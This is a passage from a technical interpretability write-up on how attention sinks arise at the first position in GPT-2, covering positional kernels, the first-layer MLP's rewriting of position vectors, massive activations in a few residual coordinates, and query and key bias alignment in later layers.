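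GPT-2 shows a similar change. Kamoda and colleagues found a high T^p at position 1, but for a token at position 501 the softmax suppresses it in the heads they plotted. They describe the division as a kind of "if-then" condition that raises the attended token's weight if that token is the first. All heads share σ_1, so one property of the input can produce this effect in many heads at once if their undivided scores are negative. Whether a head then uses the first token as a sink depends on the head and the input length. Kamoda and colleagues also cite a finding that in GPT-2 medium, the first token's value vector is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head that attends to such a token adds very little to the residual stream.

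A large variance alone, however, is not enough to produce the exception. If p_1 pointed in the same direction as p_2 and were only longer, its score before division by σ_1 would grow in proportion to its length. But σ_1 would grow proportionally less, because it also includes the variance of the token embedding, so the score after division would be more negative. The vector p_1 must therefore also point in a different direction, one in which its extra length adds little to the negative score. Kamoda and colleagues derived their explanation from the weights and did not test it by changing only the length of p_1.

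The effect is also limited to the first layer. It shows how p_1 can attract attention there, but the stronger sink in layers 4 to 11 depends on the vectors that reach those layers.

### Positional kernels

The six terms describe scores, whereas a head's output depends on the weights after the softmax. A positional kernel carries the split between position and content over to the weights. It starts by writing each key as a sum of a fixed part for the position and a part for the content:

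```
k_j = P_j + E_j

exp(q_i · k_j / 8) = exp(q_i · P_j / 8) × exp(q_i · E_j / 8)
```

The exponential turns the sum into a product. Normalising the position factor on its own gives the kernel, and the attention weight is the kernel multiplied by a content factor f and normalised again:

```
kernel_ij = exp(q_i · P_j / 8) / Σ_k exp(q_i · P_k / 8)
f_ij      = exp(q_i · E_j / 8)

α_ij = kernel_ij f_ij / Σ_k kernel_ik f_ik
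```

In the first layer, the kernel is the attention pattern that would result if every token in the text were the same. It collects the terms T^p, T^pp and T^ep, and the content factor collects the other three. The kernel can vary with the attending token, but in practice its general shape hardly changes.

The sum of the squared kernel weights measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Its inverse is an effective number of tokens:

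```
N_eff = 1 / Σ_j kernel_ij²
```

A kernel that is uniform over m tokens gives exactly m. The 12 heads of the first layer fall into a few groups:

| Heads | Shape of the kernel | Apparent use |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | mainly the last five or so tokens | joining the pieces of a word |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | decays over about 50 tokens | summarising the surrounding text |
| 1 | decays slowly | finding recent copies of the attending token |
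| 5 | nearly uniform | finding copies anywhere in the text |
| 11 | nearly uniform | unclear |

Head 5 attends nearly uniformly across positions, although its bias terms favour the first. Its position scores differ little compared with the effect of a matching token, so position mainly determines which copy gets the most attention when that token appears several times.

The six heads with a 50-token kernel have such similar kernels that one can treat them as a single unit. Their content factors also depend only weakly on the attending token. For a given attending token, their combined output is then roughly

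```
output_i ≈ Σ_j kernel_ij u(t_j)
```

where u(t) is a fixed vector for each token t in the vocabulary. This is a "bag of words": the output reflects which tokens occurred recently but almost nothing about their order.

The approximation treats the denominator Σ_k kernel_ik f_ik as a constant, which is plausible because it is an average over many tokens. If the content factors were independent, the denominator's variance would be that of a single factor divided by N_eff. With the kernel spread evenly over 50 tokens, its standard deviation would be about a seventh of a single factor's. In ordinary prose, the error should be at most about 25% in heads 6 and 8, the worst of the six, which give keywords and common function words quite different weights.

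The approximation can predict, almost entirely from the weights, what the units of the first MLP respond to. About 100 of the 3,072 hidden units receive a strong contribution from these six heads. Unit 704, for example, distinguishes British from American English. "£", "favour" and "colour" raise its activation, while "color" and "center" lower it. For a unit that responds to religious texts, the predicted activation roughly follows the real one but is off by about 0.5 at individual tokens.

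LayerNorm keeps position and content from separating completely, because it divides by σ_j, which depends on both. For the six broad heads, this matters little near the middle of the context window, where the position part of the exponent is close to zero and a slightly different σ_j barely changes it. Near position 1,000, the position part is about 5. Token embeddings can change σ_j by up to 15%, and a change that large would shift the exponent there by about 0.75 and change the position factor by about a factor of two.

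When an input begins with GPT-2's end-of-text token, the broad heads attend to it strongly, which weakens their summary for roughly the first 50 tokens. According to the kernel analysis, this strong attention comes from the token's content, whereas Kamoda and colleagues explain attention to position 1 by the length of p_1. Both could contribute, and testing inputs that begin with an ordinary word would help separate the two effects.

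### What reaches the MLP

Because the first token attends only to itself, none of these scores affect the attention output at position 1. The block applies the same linear map to the normalised vector every time and adds a constant. If W_VO is the sum over heads of the folded value matrix times the output matrix, and b_VO collects the constants, the vector after the first attention block is

```
a_1 = e_1 + p_1 + ((e_1 + p_1) / σ_1) W_VO + b_VO
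```

Attention does update the first token, which receives its own value vector from every head, so *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) overstates when it describes the token as never updated by attention. The update depends less on the word itself than it would at another position, because the long p_1 weakens e_1 in the normalised vector.

At every later position, attention adds a mixture:

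```
a_i = e_i + p_i + Σ_h Σ_j α_ijh ((e_j + p_j) / σ_j) W_VO,h + b_VO
```

The sum runs over all heads h and all positions j up to i. It adds the embeddings and position vectors of earlier tokens, so p_i is no longer the only position vector at position i. Position 1 contributes in proportion to the attention weight each head gives it.

Ran-Milo and colleagues estimate the position signal after the first layer as MLP(p_i) + p_i. They compared this estimate with the position vector's actual contribution to the output of the full first layer, but only at position 1, because contributions from other tokens would confound the comparison elsewhere. The median cosine similarity was 0.76, and the middle 80% of the values lay between 0.67 and 0.80. The estimate omits the attention output and LayerNorm, so it captures the general direction of the signal at position 1 but not all of it.

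## How the first-layer MLP rewrites the position vector

Ran-Milo and colleagues call their estimate of the position signal after the first layer the effective positional encoding, or EPE:

```
EPE_i = MLP(p_i) + p_i
```

MLP(p_i) is the first-layer MLP's output when its input is the position vector alone. It leaves out the token, attention and LayerNorm, so it is a useful estimate only if these don't change the result much.

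Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula for GPT-2's MLPs. With vectors as rows, it is

```
MLP(x)  = GeLU(x W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out
GeLU(z) = z Φ(z)
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero: GeLU(3) is 2.996 and GeLU(−3) is −0.004.

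Each of the 3,072 hidden neurons takes the dot product of the input with its own column of W_in, adds a bias and applies GeLU. It then multiplies its own row of W_out by the result and adds this to the output. The column determines what the neuron detects, so if the row points in nearly the opposite direction, the neuron subtracts part of what it detects. Gurnee and colleagues found that the most frequently active neurons do this and are mostly in the first quarter of the network. The MLP can therefore remove part of p_i as well as add to it.

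### When the estimate would be exact

Suppose there is no attention and no LayerNorm, so the MLP receives e + p. The position vector's contribution to the residual stream is the result with p minus the result without it:

```
N = [e + p + MLP(e + p)] - [e + MLP(e)]
  = p + MLP(e + p) - MLP(e)
```

If the MLP were linear, it would multiply its input by a fixed matrix M. Then MLP(e + p) = eM + pM, the token's part cancels, and

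```
N = p + pM = p + MLP(p) = EPE
```

GPT-2's MLP also has biases. Removing only GeLU would leave MLP(x) = xM + c, where c = b_in W_out + b_out. The constant c cancels in N but not in EPE, so EPE would equal N + c. Since c is the same at every position, it cancels when one EPE is subtracted from another.

The estimate can also work with GeLU in place, if each neuron responds either to the token or to the position but never to both. A neuron that responds only to the token produces the same output with and without p, so it drops out of N. A neuron that responds only to the position contributes its response to p minus its response to a zero input. Summing over all neurons gives

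```
EPE = N + MLP(0)
```

which is again a constant offset. Token and position embeddings in GPT-2 are nearly perpendicular, so such a division is possible. But a neuron's column can still overlap with both.

### A toy MLP

A single neuron that responds to both is enough to make EPE wrong. Take a residual stream with two coordinates and a neuron that reads the first and writes to the second. For simplicity, it uses ReLU instead of GeLU:

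```
MLP(x1, x2) = (0, 10 × max(0, x1 - 1))
```

Let both the token and the position vector be (1, 0). Neither exceeds the threshold of 1 alone, so MLP(e) and MLP(p) are both zero, but their sum does, and MLP(e + p) = (0, 10). The results are

```
EPE = (1, 0)
N   = (1, 10)
```

with a cosine similarity of only 0.10. EPE misses the response because it occurs only when the token is present. The opposite error is possible too. With e = (−2, 0) and p = (2, 0), EPE is (2, 10) but N is (2, 0), because the token keeps the neuron below its threshold.

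A second neuron can cancel the first one's nonlinearity. GeLU(z) − GeLU(−z) equals z, so two neurons with opposite columns, opposite rows and no biases together form a linear map. The error in EPE therefore depends on the trained weights and must be measured.

The same threshold lets one neuron turn a modest difference in the input into a huge value at one coordinate. Let u be the input's component along the neuron's preferred direction, and suppose that the neuron computes GeLU(20u − 30) and writes to coordinate 447 with a weight of 10:

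| | u | GeLU(20u − 30) | Added to coordinate 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 3.0 | 30 | 300 |
| Another position | 1.4 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

The inputs differ by a factor of about two, but one output is 300 and the other is close to zero. If the neuron's weight on each of the other 767 coordinates is 0.1, it adds only 3 to each of them at position 1.

An MLP applies the same weights at every position, so it can add a large value specifically at position 1 only if the vector there is distinctive. p_1 is distinctive in both length and direction. In BERT, Luo and colleagues found the outlier already present in the first position vector, whereas an MLP like this one could create an outlier from a vector that has none.

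### Testing the estimate in GPT-2

Ran-Milo and colleagues computed N_i with GPT-2's first-layer MLP for the tokens in their 300 inputs and compared it with EPE_i. The median cosine similarity is above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 1. With the first layer's attention and LayerNorm included, the median at position 1 is 0.76, as noted above.

GeLU alone therefore hardly changes the direction of the signal at position 1. Most of the discrepancy there comes from attention, LayerNorm or both. The second test restored the two together, so it can't show which matters more.

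LayerNorm could matter a lot because it sets the size of the MLP's input. In the toy example, doubling u from 1.4 to 2.8 would change the neuron's activation from −0.05 to 26. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in language models with RMSNorm, a relative of LayerNorm, the MLP is the main source of massive activations and the normalisation before it regulates their scale. If GPT-2 works similarly, EPE_1 could have roughly the right direction but the wrong length.

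Cosine similarity would not reveal such an error, because it would be the same even if EPE_1 were ten times as long as the true signal.

All inputs were 40 tokens long, so "every position" here means positions 1 to 40 out of 1,024. N_i also compares the normal input with a token that has no position vector, a case that never occurred in GPT-2's training. Replacing p_i with the average position vector, or with p_2 at position 1, would give a more realistic baseline.

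### The three large coordinates

Most of the 768 coordinates of EPE_1 are near zero. Ran-Milo and colleagues select those whose absolute value is at least three standard deviations above the mean absolute value. Only coordinates 138, 378 and 447 qualify, and each is more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

Three coordinates could not all score much higher than this. When 768 numbers are expressed as standard deviations from their mean, their squares always add up to 768. Three scores above 15 account for more than 3 × 15² = 675 of that total. If the standard deviation was taken over all 768 coordinates, coordinates 138, 378 and 447 hold at least 88% of the variance in absolute values. They must also be similar in size, since none can score above about 18 while the other two exceed 15.

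A few coordinates can thus dominate the comparison between EPE_1 and N_1. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split a cosine similarity into one contribution per coordinate:

```
cos(u, v) = Σ_k  u_k v_k / (|u| |v|)
```

They applied this to random pairs of tokens in several language models. In GPT-2's eleventh layer, they removed the three coordinates that contribute most and recomputed the cosine similarities. The new similarities explained only 35% of the variance in the originals, compared with 99.6% at the input. The pairs came from all positions, so these figures aren't measurements of EPE_1, but they show how little a cosine can depend on the other 765 coordinates.

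For EPE_1, the effect depends on the share f of the squared length that lies in the three large coordinates. If this share is the same in both vectors,

```
cos = f × cos_top + (1 - f) × cos_rest
```

where cos_top compares only the three large coordinates and cos_rest compares the others. Suppose that the large coordinates agree perfectly:

| Share f | Cosine if the rest is unrelated | cos_rest needed for a total of 0.99 |
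|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 99.5% | 0.995 | −1 |

If three coordinates hold 88% of the vector's squared length, a cosine of 0.99 would require the other 765 to agree well too, whereas at 99.5% those 765 could point in exactly opposite directions in the two vectors. The published figures are compatible with both shares, because three equal coordinates that held all of the squared length would each have a score just under 16.

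Agreement in three coordinates may be all that matters for the attention sink, since later heads receive little else from a vector like this after LayerNorm. But the 0.99 cosine is weak evidence that EPE_1 describes the whole position signal. The comparison would be much more informative with the cosine over the other 765 coordinates and the ratio of the two vectors' lengths, but Ran-Milo and colleagues report neither.

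For the full first layer, the cosine is 0.76. It would be close to 1 if the same three coordinates dominated both vectors in the same proportions. If EPE_1 lies entirely in those coordinates and their proportions are correct, they hold 0.76², or 58%, of the true signal's squared length. The position signal in the real first layer may therefore be less concentrated than EPE_1 suggests.

### Neurons that respond to position

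Earlier studies had found individual neurons that respond to position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero. They started looking for an effect of position after noticing that some neurons were never active beyond the first few tokens, whatever the text.

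To find such neurons systematically, they measured the mutual information between a neuron's activity and its position. If f_i is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position i, and f is its average over all T positions, then

```
I = (1/T) Σ_i [ f_i log(f_i / f) + (1 - f_i) log((1 - f_i) / (1 - f)) ]
```

*I* is zero if a neuron is equally likely to be active at every position. Voita and colleagues used full-length inputs of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and counted a neuron as positional if *I* exceeded 0.05.

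Some of these neurons are active at every position within certain ranges and inactive elsewhere. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten such neurons. Their ranges are shifted copies of one another that together cover all positions, and none of the ten is redundant. Neurons that switch on and off repeatedly along the text are the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. In a smaller training experiment, they appeared in the model trained for 300,000 batches but not in those trained for 50,000 or 150,000.

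The threshold of 0.05 excludes the neurons that would be most relevant to an attention sink. For a neuron that is always active at position 1 and never elsewhere, f_1 = 1 and f = 1/2048. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 0.004, less than a tenth of the threshold, even though position perfectly predicts the neuron's activity. A neuron that is active only at the start of the text would have to be active at all of the first 18 positions to reach the threshold. We can therefore infer little from the published counts of positional neurons about how many neurons respond specifically to the first position. There may be many. The beginning-of-sentence token was responsible for most of the activity of many neurons, so Voita and colleagues had to exclude it from a separate analysis.

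Gurnee and colleagues used the same measure on GPT-2. They compared copies of the small and medium models trained from five different random starting points, and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons respond to the same inputs in all five. Some of these shared neurons respond to position, mostly in the first three layers. The follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing shared neurons of all kinds changes the model's predictions far more than removing other neurons, especially in early layers.

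Gurnee and colleagues also counted 105 neurons that respond to the BOS token, and these make up most of the neurons with the largest weights in one medium-sized model. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably improve the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty. The penalty may also explain why there are so many of them. It grows with the square of a weight, so the total penalty on the output weights of ten neurons with a weight of 1 each is a tenth of the penalty for one neuron with a weight of 10. Because the same token opened every input, these neurons could be responding to the token, to its position or to both.

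Position neurons seem unnecessary in a model with a position table because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the table could have learned their output directly. But there is a reason for the model to add a massive activation later instead of storing it in the table. If p_1 contained a value of 300 in one coordinate, the first LayerNorm would shrink the first token's embedding to almost nothing before any head could read it. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that, in language models generally, the first few layers may need to process a token's meaning and pass it to other positions before the model uses that token's vector for something else. No experiment has tested this explanation in GPT-2.

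### Which layer creates the large values

Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the large coordinates at position 1 to the first-layer MLP, and write that later MLPs process the position vector similarly but more weakly. A separate block-by-block trace of coordinate 447 in GPT-2 small points to a later layer. The coordinate reaches about 3,000 at the first position, and most of the increase occurs in the MLP of "layer 2". Only a few neurons in that MLP are strongly active at the first position. Their weights to coordinate 447 mostly push it in the same direction, and so does the output bias.

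Different ways of counting layers don't resolve the disagreement, because the increase in the trace comes after the first layer either way. Ran-Milo and colleagues count from 1, since they describe layers 4 to 11 of 12 as leaving out the first three and the last. The trace numbers positions and heads from 0, so it probably numbers layers from 0 too, which would make its "layer 2" the third layer. If it numbers layers from 1, the increase is in the second.

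The layer where the sink begins suggests that the third layer produces the massive activations in GPT-2 small. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 and that attention concentrates on the affected tokens from layer 3 on. In GPT-2 small, the sink is weak in the first three layers and strong from the fourth, so if the same order holds, the massive activations should appear in the output of layer 3. Sun and colleagues also found that a single layer is enough to produce them, such as layer 4 in Llama-2-13B and layer 9 in Llama-2-70B.

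Part of the disagreement is about what counts as large. Ran-Milo and colleagues identify outlier coordinates by comparing them with the rest of EPE_1, so a value of 5 would qualify if the others were close enough to zero. Sun and colleagues require a massive activation to exceed 100. Coordinate 447 could therefore be an outlier after the first layer and become massive only in the third.

For the heads that read the vector, the final size matters less than one might expect. Suppose that the other 767 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. LayerNorm, before its gain and bias, then gives:

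| Coordinate 447 before LayerNorm | After LayerNorm | Typical size of another coordinate after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 27.7 | 0.009 |

Growth from 100 to 3,000 raises the normalised coordinate by only 4% and mainly erases what remains of the first token. In the last row, LayerNorm divides by 108, which agrees with the factor of roughly 100 in the trace. The model may not depend on the exact size either. When someone continued training the published GPT-2, the value fell from about 3,000 to 1,000, possibly because the optimiser had been reset. The later growth changes little if coordinate 447 is already near 100 after the first layer, but if it is near 10, the later MLP supplies most of what the heads detect.

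Measuring this is easy, because every block adds to the residual stream. The final value of coordinate 447 at position 1 is exactly

```
e_1[447] + p_1[447] + Σ over layers ( attention output[447] + MLP output[447] )
```

Each term of this sum is one block's contribution. For this measurement, the trace covers only one short prompt, and so only one first token. Position 1 attends only to itself, so the first token's values are the same whatever text follows it. Running each of the 50,257 tokens as a single-token input would therefore cover every possible first token.

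Even a complete set of contributions would not show what causes the later growth. The third-layer MLP might respond to p_1 itself, which is still in the residual stream, or to what the first MLP wrote. The claim that later MLPs process the position vector more weakly does not decide this, because an MLP could respond weakly to p_1 alone and strongly to a vector that the first layer has already changed. To find out, one could remove the first MLP's position signal at position 1 and measure coordinate 447 again:

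| Where coordinate 447 mainly grows | Later growth without the first MLP's signal | Role of the first MLP |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | any | creates the large value |
| Later layer | disappears | triggers growth in the later MLP |
| Later layer | continues | not needed for the large value |

The second row fits the existing evidence best. The trace and the weak sinks in the first three layers suggest that the growth comes later. But when Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 in the first MLP's output, the sink almost vanished, so the later layers seem to depend on what the first MLP writes. Recording coordinate 447 during the swap would test this directly.

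## How later layers' keys come to favour the first position

The heads in layers 4 to 11 compute attention scores from queries and keys, where each key is the residual vector after LayerNorm, multiplied by W_K. They therefore don't use p_1 or EPE_1 directly. By layer 4, early MLPs have made a few coordinates of the residual vector at position 1 very large. LayerNorm and W_K turn this vector into a key that is nearly the same for every text, and most queries in these layers score highly with that key.

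### From the residual stream to the key

The large coordinates persist because the blocks in the middle of the network hardly change them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, measured this in Llama and Qwen models, where these blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In GPT-2, too, Sun and colleagues found large values that appear early, stay roughly constant and disappear in the last layer. Their disappearance does not explain why the sink is weaker in layer 12, because the heads there read the output of layer 11, where Timkey and van Schijndel still found magnitudes up to 3,000.

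LayerNorm reduces a dominant coordinate to about 28 however large it is, so further growth adds almost nothing to the key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar saturation when they trained Llama-style models of 7 billion parameters with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 33.8%.

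A residual vector with small values can also produce an attention sink. One modified GPT-2 replaced the residual vector at position 1 with a learned vector after every MLP. The values at that position stayed between −3 and 3, but later tokens still attended to it substantially. LayerNorm removes a vector's overall scale, so a vector with a single 3 among zeros gives the same output as one with a single 3,000 among zeros.

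It is then unclear why GPT-2's value grows so large. A very large value may help because it stays dominant even if the rest of the vector grows. In GPT-2, the residual vectors of ordinary tokens grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer. If the rest of the vector at position 1 grew tenfold, the LayerNorm output for a coordinate of 100 would fall from 26.7 to 9.4, whereas the output for a coordinate of 3,000 would stay near 27.7. This is a conjecture, and the rest of the vector at position 1 may not grow that much.

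With coordinate 447 dominant, the key at position 1 is approximately

```
k_1 ≈ z_447 g_447 w_447 + (b_LN W_K + b_K)
```

where z_447 is the coordinate's value of about 28 after normalisation, g_447 is LayerNorm's gain at that coordinate, and w_447 is row 447 of W_K, a vector of 64 numbers. The part in brackets is the same in every key, so it cancels in the softmax. What distinguishes position 1 is then a fixed multiple of one row of W_K. If coordinates 138, 378 and 447 were all equally large, each would be about 16 after LayerNorm, and the key would contain a fixed mixture of three rows.

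In Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations typically occupy only one or two dimensions of a head. In Llama-2-7B, these tokens' residual vectors also have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another. A nearly constant key would explain why GPT-2's attention sink persists when the first token's embedding is erased.

### Three measurements of the score shift

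The source-agnostic shift Δ_j is the part of the score that comes from the query bias b_Q and the attended position. Written out by coordinate, it is

```
Δ_j = Σ_d β_d x_j[d],     β_d = b_Q · w_d
```

Here w_d is row d of W_K, and β_d is the bias projection at coordinate d. Δ_1 is large if the vector at position 1 and the bias projection have large values with matching signs at the same coordinates.

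Ran-Milo and colleagues computed Δ for every position in their 300 texts, in all 96 heads of layers 4 to 11. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output, so they shifted the values in each text and head to make the smallest Δ zero. The values at position 1 are much higher than those at other positions and clearly separated from them, with a long tail beyond the range of all other positions.

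Both the token and its position contribute to these values. To isolate the position's contribution, Ran-Milo and colleagues took the cosine similarity between b_Q and EPE_j W_K, the part of the key that comes from the position signal. The similarities cluster at high positive values for position 1 and are mostly negative for all other positions. The calculation uses only the model's weights, so the distribution for position 1 has 96 values, one per head.

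The negative values at other positions are probably less important than the contrast with position 1. Every EPE contains MLP(0), the constant that the first MLP produces for a zero input. If this constant, or any other component common to all positions, has a negative product with b_Q, it can make many cosines negative without affecting attention at all. A cleaner measure would subtract the average EPE first. The softmax depends only on differences such as

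```
b_Q · (EPE_1 W_K - EPE_j W_K)
```

Ran-Milo and colleagues also found that the bias projection is systematically larger in magnitude at coordinates 138, 378 and 447 than at the other 765, with some values far outside the range of the others. The first MLP therefore writes its largest values into coordinates that strongly affect Δ in later heads. Ran-Milo and colleagues call this co-adaptation, meaning that the two sets of weights adjusted to each other during training. They examined only the finished model, so they can't show which came first.

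This comparison uses absolute values, so it would look the same if the large coordinates lowered Δ_1 instead of raising it. The cosine measurement rules that out for most heads, because it includes the signs and is positive at position 1.

The formula for Δ doesn't include LayerNorm, so a gap in Δ is a gap in attention scores only if x_j is the vector after LayerNorm. Without normalisation, a coordinate of 3,000 would count about a hundred times more than it does in the scores the heads compute. LayerNorm's gain also changes how much each coordinate contributes.

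### From a score gap to a share of attention

If n tokens are available and all except the first have equal scores, the gap that gives the first token a share w is

```
gap = ln( w (n - 1) / (1 - w) )
```

For a share of 0.563 at position 30, this gives the gap of 3.6 mentioned earlier, or 29 before the division by 8.

A fixed gap produces a smaller share as the text gets longer, because more tokens compete:

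| Attending position | Share of the first token with a gap of 3.6 | Gap needed for a share of 0.563 | The same gap before division by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56% | 3.6 | 29 |
| 100 | 27% | 4.8 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 7.2 | 57 |

Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads in language models tend to count as having a sink as inputs get longer, especially under a strict threshold.

The figure of 29 is a rough guide for two reasons. First, 0.563 is an average over heads, and the average gap cannot be calculated from the average share. At position 30, a head that gives 99% of its attention to the first token needs a gap of about 64, while one that gives it 10% needs only about 9. Second, the other scores are never all equal. If they vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 after the division, a few high scores take up extra attention, and the first token's score must exceed the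 average by about 4.1 instead of 3.6.

Even so, a gap of 29 doesn't require extreme weights. Suppose coordinate 447 is about 28 at position 1 after LayerNorm and zero at every other position, and the gain is 1. Then a dot product of just over 1 between the query and row 447 of W_K is enough.

### What the queries have in common

Δ includes only the query bias, but a head uses the whole query, most of which depends on the attending token. The person who traced coordinate 447 through GPT-2 small also tested how the full queries respond to it. They raised or lowered the coordinate at position 1 by a small step of 0.1, after LayerNorm and before W_K. A change before LayerNorm would also shift the mean and so affect all the other coordinates. Raising the coordinate increased attention to position 1 in 99.9% of combinations of head and attending position, and lowering it had the opposite effect.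 The test covered the later layers, from the fifth to the last if the trace counts layers from 0.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If coordinate 447 rises by δ at position 1, the score from token i changes by

```
change in s_i1 = δ g_447 (q_i · w_447)
```

and its scores toward other positions stay the same. With a positive gain, attention to position 1 rises exactly when q_i · w_447 is positive. The test therefore counts the queries on the positive side of row 447, and about half would be there if their directions were random.

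A plot of the query directions shows the same alignment, both in the short sentence used for the test and in a 45-word text. The plot and the test measure the same dot product, so neither independently confirms the other. Both cover more than Δ, because they include everything in the query. But neither shows how strongly each query is aligned, because both count a tiny positive dot product the same as a large one.

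Queries can agree like this if the vectors they are computed from have something in common. Let m be the average of these vectors over many tokens, after LayerNorm's normalisation and gain but without its bias, and let r_i be the difference between token i and that average. The query is then

```
q_i = (b_Q + b_LN W_Q + m W_Q) + r_i W_Q
```

The part in brackets is the same for every token, so its three terms all act as query biases. Kamoda and colleagues merge the constants b_Q and b_LN W_Q in their analysis of the first layer. The third term, m W_Q, does not come from a bias parameter. For example, if one coordinate is always about 5 after LayerNorm, every query contains about 5 times the corresponding row of W_Q.

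Ran-Milo and colleagues note that other architectures that lack a query bias could use a constant coordinate in this way instead. GPT-2 can use one too, alongside b_Q, which may partly explain why the sink weakened but did not disappear when they removed b_Q.

The common component could be large. In the short test sentence, the residual vectors at different positions have cosine similarities above 0.5. For n vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine of c, the squared length of their mean is

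```
|mean|² = c + (1 - c)/n
```

If c is 0.5 and n is large, the mean accounts for about half of each vector's squared length. This is a rough estimate for GPT-2, because it comes from one sentence and LayerNorm's gain can change the proportions. One exception is the last layer's vector at the token just before "n't" in "won't", which is unlike the others, presumably because the next token is almost certain there.

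### Heads with and without a sink

Attention favours position 1 only if the other keys score lower. In GPT-2 small, the keys at later positions almost always have a negative dot product with row 447, the direction that most queries favour. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar pattern in language models generally, where a query tends to have a positive cosine similarity with the keys of tokens that have massive activations and a negative one with other keys. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that scores toward the tokens with massive activations are slightly positive on average, while many other scores are negative.

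Not every head is arranged this way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a typical head that has a sink with one that doesn't, using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors on a flat map. In the head with a sink, the queries lie closer to the sink's keys than to other keys, whereas in the other head they are about equally far from both. The maps are only suggestive, because t-SNE distorts distances and attention depends on dot products rather than distances.

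Stronger evidence comes from models trained with different head sizes. If a sink requires keys that are clearly separate from the others, small heads should have fewer sinks, because they have fewer dimensions in which to separate keys. The table shows models with the same total number of dimensions, divided among more or fewer heads.

| Dimensions per head | Heads per layer | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
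|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 256 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 128 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 32 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | 16 | 52.1% | 10.1 |

The share of heads with a sink rises steadily with head size, and most of the increase occurs below 64 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's heads. However, the models with larger heads also have fewer of them. In each layer, 11.0% of 512 heads is about 56, whereas 52.1% of 16 heads is about 8. The results support the idea that a head needs enough dimensions to form a sink, but they don't show that models with small heads have fewer sinks in total.

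### Small keys and small values

It might seem that the first token attracts attention because its key is unusually long. Gu and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3-8B, where the first token's residual vector is much longer than average but its key and value are much shorter. The score is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

```
q_i · k_1 = |q_i| |k_1| cos(q_i, k_1)
```

In Llama-3-8B, the product of the query and key lengths is comparatively small for the first token, so its high attention score comes from the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the keys and values at the first position are likewise substantially shorter than those at later positions.

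For GPT-2, though, the length of a key is not very informative. Its keys contain the bias b_K, which has no influence on attention but does change their lengths and angles. A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the query be 1, the first key 2 and another key −3:

| | First key | Other key | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a key bias | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| With a key bias of −2 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

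The bias reduces the larger, positive score to zero and makes the first key look negligible, but it doesn't change the attention weights or the gap between the scores.

This explains an apparent contradiction in GPT-2 small. In one head of a middle layer, most queries have a positive dot product with row 447 but a negative one with the complete key at position 1. The sign changes only when b_K is added. The other keys in that head are longer and produce even lower scores, so position 1 still has the highest score.

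A head's output is the sum of the value vectors weighted by attention, so a shorter value vector contributes less at the same weight. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is a twentieth as long as the others. The output is then at most 0.9/20 + 0.1 = 14.5% as long as an ordinary value vector. Attending mostly to the first token therefore nearly switches the head off for the token doing the attending.

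The head's small contribution is nearly constant. Sun and colleagues split Llama-2-7B's attention output into contributions from tokens with massive activations and from all other tokens. The first contribution is nearly identical for every attending token and very similar across texts. They conclude that the model uses these tokens as biases, with a fixed key to attract attention and a fixed value to add to the output.

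To test this idea, they trained a version of GPT-2 that had an extra learned key k′ and value v′ in every head. These belong to no token, and the head can attend to them as it would to an ordinary position:

```
weight on the extra pair = exp(q_i · k′ / 8) / ( exp(q_i · k′ / 8) + Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / 8) )
```

This model did not develop massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra key-value pair, even in the first layer. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 trained for the same 50,000 steps. GPT-2 apparently does not need to build a fixed key and value at the first position when it is already given them.

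Adding an extra key and value fixed at zero did not prevent massive activations. Every query scores exactly zero with such a key, so a head can direct most of its attention there only by making its other scores negative. Adding a learned value to every output, without an extra key, did not prevent them either. The learned key and the learned value therefore both seem to matter, although each variant was a small model trained on about 2 billion tokens.

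### The first position against all others

In GPT-2's later layers, the evidence shows a preference for the first position over all others, not one that declines gradually across positions. The bias alignment is positive at position 1 and mostly negative elsewhere. When p_2 replaced p_1, the first token received only about half the attention that an even split would give it. If the preference declined gradually, the first token would have kept much of its share. Researchers sometimes describe the attention sink more loosely, as a preference for early tokens.

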